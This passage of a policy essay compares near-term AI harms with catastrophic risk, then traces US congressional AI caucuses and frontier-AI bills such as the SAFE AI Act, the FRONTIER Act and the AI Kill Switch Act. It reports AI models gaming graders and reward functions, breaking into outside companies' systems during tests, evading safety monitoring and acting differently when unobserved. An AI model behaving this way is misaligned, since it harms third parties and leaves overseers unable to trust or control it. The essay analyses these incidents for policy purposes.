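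In both the flattery and the break-in, the company scored a system on one thing while wanting another, and the system acted to raise its score. The break-in took more skill than the flattery, which needs only a user who enjoys it. It required a long series of steps against a company that had no part in the test. If the fault remains as models become more capable, the damage it can do will grow.

The best evidence that bad scoring can lead to such attacks comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on, or could have, then tested it in simulations that drew on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated confinement, attacked simulated companies, and tampered with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making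 biological weapons. The same model had not behaved as badly before this training, so the training probably caused the change.

The experiment does not prove that bad scoring caused the real incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four earlier cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they had no access. Anthropic found recklessness and a habit it called biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. One model kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it was not. But Anthropic found no definitive root cause in the training data, and biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. The tests were also confusing. In one, the fictional target had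 the same name as a real company.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same kind of fault. He told the Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the Forbes Australia article *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

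These incidents fall far short of a takeover. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight, and a takeover would probably require all of these. The deliberately mistrained model is less reassuring because it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Christiano's forecast depends on whether more capable models will go from cheating on a task to taking control of whoever grades it, which no experiment has settled.

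Whether a fix for a present harm passes the transfer test largely depends on how the company makes it. Withdrawing one flattering update protects its users but does nothing about the next model. Finding and repairing bad training tasks should help with both flattery and break-ins. In spring 2026 Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for problems, including cheating and broken tasks. It suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. Anthropic has an interest in that answer, but its guess is plausible, and the experiment with the 80 tasks supports it.

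Fixing a present harm can also make the catastrophic risk worse. If a company penalises every visible sign of cheating, training may favour models that cheat without visible signs. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, although it discovered that some training runs had done so by accident. Even when the company rewarded honesty, one model learned to collect the reward by adding too many disclaimers, and three days of training had to be discarded. Customers may be satisfied with a chatbot that has only learned to flatter less obviously, but in a system that people might lose control of, hidden faults are more dangerous than visible ones.

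### Hurried release, weak testing and late disclosure

Many engineering disasters have organisational causes, and people in both camps complain that AI companies hurry. OpenAI's release of the flattering chatbot is an example. The company later explained that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But it had no specific test for flattery, the results of its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so it released the model.

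The clearest case of late disclosure did almost no harm. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as somebody who might know about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, 81 days after the model filled in the form. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that American authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

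Such delays may come from slow detection as well as slow reporting. In August, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had neglected tests, especially those run with outside partners, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and nobody at the company knew until August. A July search of about 141,000 records missed the batch containing the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

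On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic checked its own tests only because of that announcement, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. This is good evidence that quick disclosure passes the transfer test. If a rule made companies report false police tips within days, they would have to monitor their systems closely enough to find the tips, and this monitoring would also reveal worse behaviour. Other companies would learn from the reports what to look for.

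Such a disclosure rule covers only what a company has noticed, and a company that fears penalties may prefer not to look. Early reports can also be wrong. In July Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. Disclosure also helps only if there is a later incident to prevent, so it is more useful against a series of small failures than against a single irreversible one.

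Testing before release is the more popular remedy. If a law required companies to test each new model for present harms, such as flattery and bad medical advice, before selling it, they would have to employ testers, give them access to the finished model, and leave time between training and sale. They would also need somebody with the authority to hold a model back. All of this would be useful for catching a model that could help with a biological weapon or escape its operators' control.

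Tests for one kind of harm carry over poorly to the other. A model may pass every test for flattery and still be able to explain how to make a pathogen. Companies also tend to test for what has already gone wrong. Anthropic tested its models before release, but the tests "did not warn us". It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It has since added one, just as a company embarrassed by a flattering chatbot can add a test for flattery. Adding tests after failures is a reasonable way to deal with harms that a society can survive and learn from, but it cannot be relied on to find a fault before it causes a catastrophe.

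Tests can also mislead. When Anthropic re-created part of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company was cautious about what the result meant for the real world. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the questioner told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which makes it harder to test a model by asking it questions.

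Checking a model at release may also be too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The tester can also cause the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A law that only demanded more testing would have produced more such runs. To reduce catastrophic risk as well as present harms, the law would have to cover models that companies use only internally and set rules for containing the tests.

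### Accumulated harm

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) looked at society, whereas the arguments so far concern AI systems and the companies that make them. It used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk, one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, as well as a collapse or dictatorship from which people never recover. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. A war between great powers, for example, might not end civilisation but could push countries into using nuclear or biological weapons.

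Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI already in use is a risk factor in several ways, none of which requires AGI:

- Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and choose it to hold attention. This spreads false information and divides people, so governments find it harder to pass laws and the public is less willing to cooperate in an emergency.
- Countries that see AI as a race may come to distrust each other, which raises the risk of nuclear war. Developers in a hurry may also neglect safety, and this would matter a great deal if one of them built AGI.
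- Surveillance helps governments to control their citizens, and might let a repressive regime last indefinitely.

Their best evidence is the Covid-19 pandemic. Masks, quarantine and vaccination worked only if people took part, and conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely on social media. Such misinformation would do more harm if the disease were deadlier. But the pandemic supports only part of the argument. It shows that misinformation can make a disaster worse, but no society came close to permanent collapse.

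*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024, journal version 2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, generalizes this line of thought by distinguishing two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an existential catastrophe would come from a sudden, overwhelming event, typically the action of a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms gradually weaken the systems people depend on, until those systems collapse after a trigger they would once have withstood. Most of these smaller harms are what people call ethical or social risks, so if the accumulative hypothesis is right, work on near-term harms would already address catastrophic risk.

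Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as a defender of the decisive view, since Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". The two views are closer than this suggests, because Ord also popularised the idea of a risk factor, and someone can believe that the final disaster will be one event while accepting that years of smaller damage made it possible. The distinction matters more for deciding where to spend money. A government should concentrate on the few companies that could build a single powerful system if that is the main danger, but spread its effort across elections, news, privacy and power grids if the danger is accumulation.

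The main difficulty with the accumulative argument is that it makes nearly every public problem a risk factor for catastrophe, since recessions, bad schools and corrupt officials also weaken societies. That may well be true, but it does not help anyone choose between problems. The argument also requires harms to build up faster than people repair them. Courts, regulators and ordinary habits adapt, and a society that has dealt with one wave of fake videos may cope better with the next. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately left out most of AI's benefits, some of which would help with the same dangers, so their paper cannot show that the net effect is bad.

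If the argument is right, every cure passes the transfer test, so the question is how much each one helps. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no estimates, but they make a rough comparison by counting connections in a diagram, and call any such deduction "speculative at best". By this count, tension between states matters most because it affects five of the six sources of risk they consider, while state surveillance of citizens affects only one. A privacy campaigner who hoped to use catastrophic risk to show that their cause is urgent would find that the argument better supports work on arms races, which most near-term groups do little about.

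### The same misuse at greater scale

Criminals already break into computers to steal money and data, and a group could kill many people by using the same methods to shut down hospitals or a national power grid. The skill involved in cyberattacks is also increasing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the Hugging Face breach as a sign that models can carry out more complex, multi-step operations, particularly without their usual safeguards. OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common.

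The hacking skills that make a model useful to a thief can also let it escape the network its owners have confined it to, so cyberattacks have become part of the problem of losing control of AI. In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treated cybersecurity as relevant to catastrophic risk only through its effect on relations between states, which now looks too narrow.

Several measures therefore help against both present harms and catastrophic risks. OpenAI reported the flaw its models had used to reach the internet so that the software's maker could repair it. The repair protects customers from thieves and also removes one way for a model to get out. Filters that companies built to stop people using AI for hacking also help against hacking by the model itself. Anthropic found that the filters on its publicly released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The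 filters were not in place during those incidents because testers normally work without them. They also would not stop somebody who stole a model and ran it without filters.

The scale of a harm also affects how good a defence must be. In a hypothetical example, a filter stops 99 percent of attempts. This works very well against fraud, because it prevents almost all the losses and a bank can repay the remaining victims. But suppose 100 people independently try to get help with a weapon that could kill millions. The chance that the filter stops all of them is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent, so there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A company whose defences are good enough for everyday crime may therefore have made useful progress on the catastrophic problem but still be far from solving it.

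Deterrence is also weaker against catastrophic risks. Police and courts discourage fraud by making it risky and unprofitable, but a fanatic who expects to die in an attack may not care about punishment, and it is unclear what punishing an AI system would achieve. Governments would have to rely more on preventing attacks and limiting the damage.

### Harms with little in common

Some pairs of harms share almost nothing that a policy could act on. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program because it marked down applications containing the word "women's". The program had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men. A company can address such a bias by comparing how the software treats different groups, changing the data, or no longer using software for hiring.

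These measures don't reduce the risk of an engineered pathogen, because an AI system that helps someone design one may be working correctly and doing exactly what its user asks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who call this danger "admittedly speculative", cite a 2022 demonstration by the drug researcher Fabio Urbina and colleagues. The researchers had a program that proposed new medicines and penalised any it predicted would be toxic. They changed it to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. Remedies for this kind of misuse include limiting access to such tools and having suppliers check who orders dangerous materials.

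The hiring program can be described as another case of training on an imperfect measure, since it learned who had been hired in the past instead of who would do the job well. That description is fair, but a cause defined so generally can cover almost anything. Auditing the hiring program would not correct the rewards of a frontier model or control the supply of dangerous materials.

Age checks on companion chatbots, which are programs that play the part of a friend or partner, also do little to prevent catastrophe. Families and states have sued companies over harm to young users. Even if the checks kept out every child, the company would still train the same model in the same way and sell it to adults, and its research models would be unaffected. Someone who wants help with a weapon is probably an adult and would pass the check. A check that recorded people's identities might help investigators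 trace such a person, but one designed to protect privacy would confirm only the user's age.

A different remedy for the same harm might also help reduce catastrophic risk. If a law stopped companies from rewarding chatbots for users' approval or for the time they spend talking, the companies would have to find better measures of whether a conversation did any good. The methods they developed could improve the training of more capable models, provided that companies did not use them only for companion products. Protecting children is reason enough for age checks, but a catastrophic-risk group that campaigns for them is mainly doing its allies a favour and should expect one in return.

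## Congressional AI caucuses and the bills around them, 2017 to 2026

Baum hoped that institutions created for near-term AI would last until more capable systems arrived, and would then deal with those too. The bipartisan AI caucus in the US House of Representatives is close to a test of this. Members founded it in 2017, when nearly all the AI in use was narrow, and it still existed in 2026, when the heads of AI companies were warning about systems beyond human control. During those nine years it could have extended its work to AGI with almost no effort, since a caucus can change what it discusses without passing a law.

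### What a caucus can and cannot do

A bill in the House goes first to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. If they approve it, the majority party's leaders normally decide whether the whole House votes on it. A caucus has no formal role in this process and can't amend a bill or subpoena a document. House rules also give it no budget or staff of its own, so aides to the members who run it do its work on top of their other duties.

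An AI caucus gets its influence from information and contacts. It can invite experts to brief members and, more usefully, the aides who draft bills and advise members how to vote. It also helps sponsors find co-sponsors, the members who sign on to a bill to show support. A Democrat who needs a Republican partner on AI can start with the Republicans who attend the briefings.

Caucuses can also influence policy by letter. In September 2026, while President Trump was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) wrote to urge Trump to seek closer coordination with China on testing AI and reporting incidents. The caucus is a general bipartisan group, but it had formed a working group on AI. The letter shows that a caucus can get members of both parties to agree quickly, though its requests do not bind the president.

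The AI caucus could have briefed people on AGI, found sponsors for bills about it, and told the rest of Congress that the subject mattered. It should be judged on those things, because it could never have regulated AGI itself.

### The House AI Caucus and the bill that defined AGI

Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, and John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, founded the House AI Caucus in May 2017. Delaney later left Congress to run for president, and Jerry McNerney of California replaced him as the Democratic co-chair. Olson and McNerney described the early years in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, an interview that seems to date from 2019. McNerney said that caucus meetings usually attract few people, but that an average of about 15 members of Congress came to the AI meetings and their aides often packed the room. One reason for the turnout was the fear that AI would eliminate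 jobs.

Olson, the caucus's founder, knew about the catastrophic-risk argument and rejected it. He told the audience that smart people bring up AI and "they say Armageddon", but "That's not what this is about." He said that machines would never become human and that people would control what they did. He wanted programmers to worry instead about human biases getting into the programs.

Yet Olson and Delaney had already sponsored a bill that defined AGI. They introduced the House version of the FUTURE of AI Act in December 2017, and Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Edward Markey introduced it in the Senate. The bill distinguished narrow AI from AGI, which it called "a notional future artificial intelligence system" at least as advanced as a person across the range of cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. Under this demanding definition, a machine that could do every office job but had no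 social skill would not count as AGI.

The bill made little use of the term. It would have created an advisory committee in the Department of Commerce to study issues such as jobs, competitiveness, bias, and legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law. Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it expired with that Congress in January 2019.

Congress later reused the parts of the founders' failed bill that dealt with present AI. In 2018 it put a very similar description of AI into the annual defence authorisation act, but left out the definition of AGI, which was the bill's only passage about more capable systems. In the defence act that became law in January 2021, it also created a National AI Advisory Committee at the Department of Commerce, much like the one the failed bill had proposed.

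The caucus's leaders had more success with the government's own use of AI. McNerney had proposed a bill to create a centre of AI expertise for federal agencies and new ways to hire specialists, and Congress enacted a version of it in December 2020. Baum thought this type of capacity would carry over to later systems. But the law was meant to help agencies buy and use AI, and staff who can do that cannot necessarily judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

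In December 2018 the Congressional AI Caucus described its mission as teaching policymakers how progress in AI affects technology, the economy and society, and making sure Americans get as much good from it as they can. In July 2026 the mission on its website had the same wording and still did not mention AGI, safety or security.

The wording was always broad enough to cover AGI, so the absence of the term does not prove that the caucus never held a briefing on it. Baum had recommended general language because it leaves room for such subjects. But someone still has to decide to take them up, and the caucus's leaders never made AGI or catastrophic risk part of its stated purpose.

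### The Senate caucus and two long reports

Rob Portman, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, started a Senate AI caucus in March 2019. Like its House counterpart, it focused mainly on research funding, national competitiveness and the government's use of AI. Mike Rounds became the Republican co-chair after Portman retired.

In 2023 Heinrich and Rounds joined Todd Young and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, in a working group that held nine private forums for senators. Most covered topics such as jobs, elections and copyright, but one covered "doomsday scenarios". This was an advance on Olson's position, because Senate leaders were now inviting debate about catastrophe instead of treating it as off-topic.

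The working group's roadmap of May 2024 included a short passage on AGI in its chapter on national security, noting that experts disagreed about what AGI was and when a system would qualify. The senators asked the relevant committees to define AGI better, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then work out a policy. Young had co-sponsored a definition more than six years earlier, so Congress had made little progress on defining AGI. The roadmap was much more specific about funding, calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence.

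The House set up its own task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Two Californians led it, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. The task force's report, published that December, has 66 findings and more than 80 recommendations in 15 chapters, on subjects including privacy, civil rights, farming, health care and small business. None of the chapters is about AGI or catastrophic risk. The report advised Congress to proceed incrementally and to leave regulation to the agencies that already oversaw each sector, such as health and finance. It also found little evidence at the time for restricting models that anyone can download.

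This was sensible advice for narrow AI. A health regulator knows what a bad diagnosis looks like, and Congress can usually correct a mistake in the rules later. The advice was less helpful for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no sector, or for a catastrophe, which would leave little chance to correct the rules afterward. The members had learned a great deal from studying AI for most of a year, but that did not by itself lead them to consider AGI.

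AGI did get into federal law soon afterwards, through a defence bill instead. In 2025 members of Congress proposed a Pentagon committee on AGI, and that December's defence authorisation act required one, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or reach AGI, and plan how the armed forces should adopt, oversee and respond to them. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it.

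That success probably owes more to the type of bill than to any caucus. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so a short provision can become law without a separate vote. Such a provision has to be about defence, however, so the committee can prepare the Pentagon for AGI but has no authority over the companies that might build it.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three House members launched a separate caucus. Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia lead it with Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Whitesides's office lists the caucus's concerns as catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). These are the central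 concerns of the catastrophic-risk agenda, though the caucus's five tasks do not mention AGI by name.

The new caucus plans to keep members and their aides informed and put them in touch with experts, as the old caucus always did. It also plans to write bills, endorse existing ones, campaign in public, and call in developers and officials when a serious incident happens. Members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI can use the caucus to join the debate.

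Cybersecurity connects the caucus's agenda to present harms. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, quotes a caucus document on how AI has reduced the skill needed for computer attacks, putting infrastructure, personal data and banks at risk. A member with no opinion about superintelligence can join for this reason, since voters already suffer from data theft. The caucus's five tasks don't include bias or child safety, which are much larger parts of the near-term agenda.

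Smalley counts 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. The announcement lists the three co-chairs separately, so the whole group had 29 members, eight of them Republicans. Three of those eight represent Utah.

| | Members | Share of the 435 House seats |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members, without the co-chairs | 26 | 6.0% |
| Founding members and co-chairs | 29 | 6.7% |
| Republicans among all 29 | 8 | 1.8% |
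| Votes to pass a bill if everyone votes | 218 | 50.1% |

If all 29 members backed the same bill, they would still need 189 more votes to pass it. The group includes about one in ten House Democrats but fewer than one in 25 House Republicans. Smalley calls the Republican number notable because the White House firmly opposed regulating AI. That is fair, since joining carried some political risk for them, but the number is still small for a group that hopes to bring bills to a vote.

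The group may have more influence than its size suggests. Its members include Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Jim Himes, who holds the same position on the intelligence committee. When control of the House changes, each committee's senior member from the new majority usually becomes its chair, and the Democrats were due to take over in January 2027. A sympathetic chair can schedule hearings and votes on AI, which may help a bill more than the support of a dozen ordinary co-sponsors.

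### Training or replacement

Beyer co-chairs both caucuses. Of the old caucus's other three co-chairs, Obernolte and Doris Matsui are founding members of the new one, and Michael McCaul is not. McCaul had already decided to leave Congress at the end of the term, so his absence is weak evidence of his views.

This overlap fits Baum's argument from expertise, which holds that the old caucus introduced members and aides to AI while the stakes were low, so they knew enough to act when the technology became dangerous. The dates offer some support. In March 2026, four months before the break-in, Beyer joined the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Mike Lawler in introducing a bill to make developers disclose how they train and test their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). In June, also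 before the break-in, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act of nearly 300 pages, which would have taken more than a few weeks to write.

The old caucus may not deserve much of the credit for this. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* traces the June draft to the House task force, which had a mandate from party leaders and a report to finish. At least seven of the task force's 24 members helped found the new caucus. Some had also learned about AI elsewhere. Obernolte earned a master's degree in the subject long before 2017, and Beyer studied machine learning at a university in Virginia. People like that would probably have joined any AI group in Congress, so their presence in both caucuses does not show that the old one prepared them for the new one.

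Several of the people who did most for the catastrophic-risk agenda worked outside the AI caucuses. Whitesides entered Congress only in January 2025. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal led a judiciary subcommittee that held hearings on AI in 2023, and that September they proposed licensing advanced models. Eight months later, the AI caucus's co-chairs helped publish a roadmap that asked other committees to define AGI.

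Alternatively, the old caucus may have been unsuited to the new problem, so its members had to build something else. Whitesides comes close to saying so. He thinks most other House groups focus on educating members or writing bills within their own party, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). He wants the new caucus to be "a conduit" for refining legislation and getting it to the House floor. As a founder, he has a reason to say his group fills a gap, but the old caucus's published mission supports him.

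Beyer, Obernolte and Matsui's choice is better evidence. They were three of the four people running the old caucus and could have proposed adding advanced AI to its mission, but they joined a second caucus instead. One likely explanation is that teaching and campaigning require different memberships. A member who thinks AGI is hype can comfortably attend a briefing on it, but won't want to belong to a group that endorses bills about it. The old caucus could keep a large, bipartisan membership as long as it took no side, which made it poorly suited to promoting legislation.

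The caucus did not take up AGI, although some of its leaders did. The training account probably holds for a few people, with the task force contributing more than the caucus. The replacement account fits the caucus itself better. This is a weaker result than Baum hoped for, because the knowledge was only useful once the people who had it formed another group, and the timing of the new caucus owed more to the incidents of July 2026 than to nine years of briefings. The old caucus's limits were not inevitable, since the Problem Solvers Caucus had no AI mandate and still took up AI safety by setting up a working group.

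### From visibility to the power to stop a model

Congress was working on AI legislation before the new caucus formed. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 16 September, ten House members, six of whom later helped to found the caucus, told their leaders that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and that the House should move them forward. They described the summer's incidents as "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). If they were right about the committees, Congress lacked floor time, which only its leaders can provide.

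The FRONTIER Act is the best documented of these bills. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, whose June draft would have suspended some state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, with two more sponsors from each party. This bill would still preempt, or override, state law on the same subject, but more narrowly than the June draft.

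The July bill set a compute threshold, applying to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, a "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

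A third level above this covered "very large" developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the audit of a large developer would check only whether it was following its own framework, even if that framework was weak. For a very large developer, an independent organisation licensed by the government would judge whether the safety practices were good enough. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or deployment.

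The bill's definition of an incident was close to the concerns of the catastrophic-risk agenda. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists as incidents theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and, outside a designed evaluation, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The exception for evaluations would spare companies from reporting every deception in a test built to provoke it, but the summer's break-ins also happened during tests. The reporting duty would have applied to them only if officials had treated them as loss of control.

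On the same day, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Such an order works only while the company can still carry it out. The duty to maintain that ability may be more useful, since it applies before anything has gone wrong.

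Rep. George Whitesides co-led a bill aimed at an earlier stage, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to his office, it would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, track the extent to which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Such research is the mechanism behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The bill responded to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing this research.

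Three stronger proposals followed within about two weeks of the caucus's launch. Beyer, Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, all caucus members, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the day the caucus opened and a draft of the text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, and Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill below is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in its September 2025 version.

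| Bill | Regulator | Trigger | Power over a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department, through CAISI | Use of a frontier model, inside the company or outside it | Commerce secretary can block release or order an emergency halt | Federal rules are a minimum, and states may go further |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release of an advanced model | No release without approval | Stronger state laws stay in force |
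| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Training above 10^26 operations in the July text | Government can block a dangerous model | Stronger state laws stay in force; the July text overrode states on three functions |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Training above 10^26 operations | No deployment unless the developer takes part in federal testing | No override |

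The proposals differ most in practice in what happens if the government does nothing. The MONITOR Act's licensing system makes a company wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed agency would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones. With an emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, the company can go ahead unless an official decides that the danger is imminent, so an understaffed agency would miss some dangerous models. The SAFE draft falls between these approaches. It requires models to meet government standards and lets the commerce secretary block one that seems unacceptably dangerous.

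The bills also differ on who does the testing. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations, so the government would need to hire fewer experts, whose private-sector salaries it can't match. But if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, as they do with financial auditors, lenient verifiers may get more business. How well this worked would depend largely on how strictly the regulator licensed verifiers.

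The SAFE draft's clearest advantage is that it covers internal use. A rule that applied only after release would not have covered the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would then have had a claim against OpenAI without waiting for officials to act. This liability would help ordinary people harmed by a commercial product's unintended actions just as much.

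Hashim and colleagues think the draft's most important provision is the one that would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No instrument made for narrow AI had a comparable power, because rapid self-improvement isn't a concern with systems such as credit-scoring software. The draft's weakness is that most of it would take 18 months to apply, although the emergency power would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the delayed parts would apply from July 2028.

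The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the job of testing AI models to the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling secrets. Developers would face fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part in the testing programme. The department would also have to draw up options for superintelligence, including nationalisation. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

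A bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, would permanently ban superintelligence without waiting for test results, and would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the effort in the House, is also a founding member of the new caucus. The ban depends on its definition even more than the other bills do. Those bills can start from a measurable event, such as a release or an amount of computing. Under a ban, an official must decide that a system would be superintelligent, ideally before anyone builds it.

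Members of the same 29-member caucus are therefore sponsoring bills that would put three different departments in charge, one of which does not exist yet. The caucus can't decide for the House which bill to pass, but it could endorse one, which would test whether its members agree on a policy or only that one is needed.

### State law, allies and votes

The bills' treatment of state law reversed in six months. The June draft would have suspended state rules on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a plan to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. By December, none of the three new bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift.

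Groups from both agendas signed a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent to senators on 16 September. They included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The signers named three minimum terms for a federal law: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to do more.

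This looks like one of Stix and Maas's incompletely theorized agreements, except that the letter gives the catastrophic-risk side's reason, that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". It mentions extra safety rules for children's chatbots only as something else that deserves attention. The consumer groups may have come to share the worry about catastrophic risk, but they also had something to gain. The part of the letter most useful to both sides was about leaving states free to regulate, and a federal law that did so would protect the state rules on privacy and children that the consumer groups had spent years winning.

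Senator Cantwell has tried to cover both agendas in one plan. She sponsored the FUTURE of AI Act in 2017, which included a notional definition of AGI. In October 2026 she proposed six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" together, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). As the committee's senior Democrat, she was in line to chair it in January. A combined bill can win over more people, but it also gives more people a reason to oppose it, and a dispute over copyright or privacy could delay rules on loss of control.

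Dropping preemption may have reduced Republican support. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The revised version had no Republican sponsor by early December, though Trahan was still talking to Obernolte. Of the three new bills, only the SAFE draft was bipartisan, with Maloy as its one Republican. Republican sponsorship fell as the bills became stronger and more state-friendly, but preemption may not be the only cause, since the new bills changed in other ways too.

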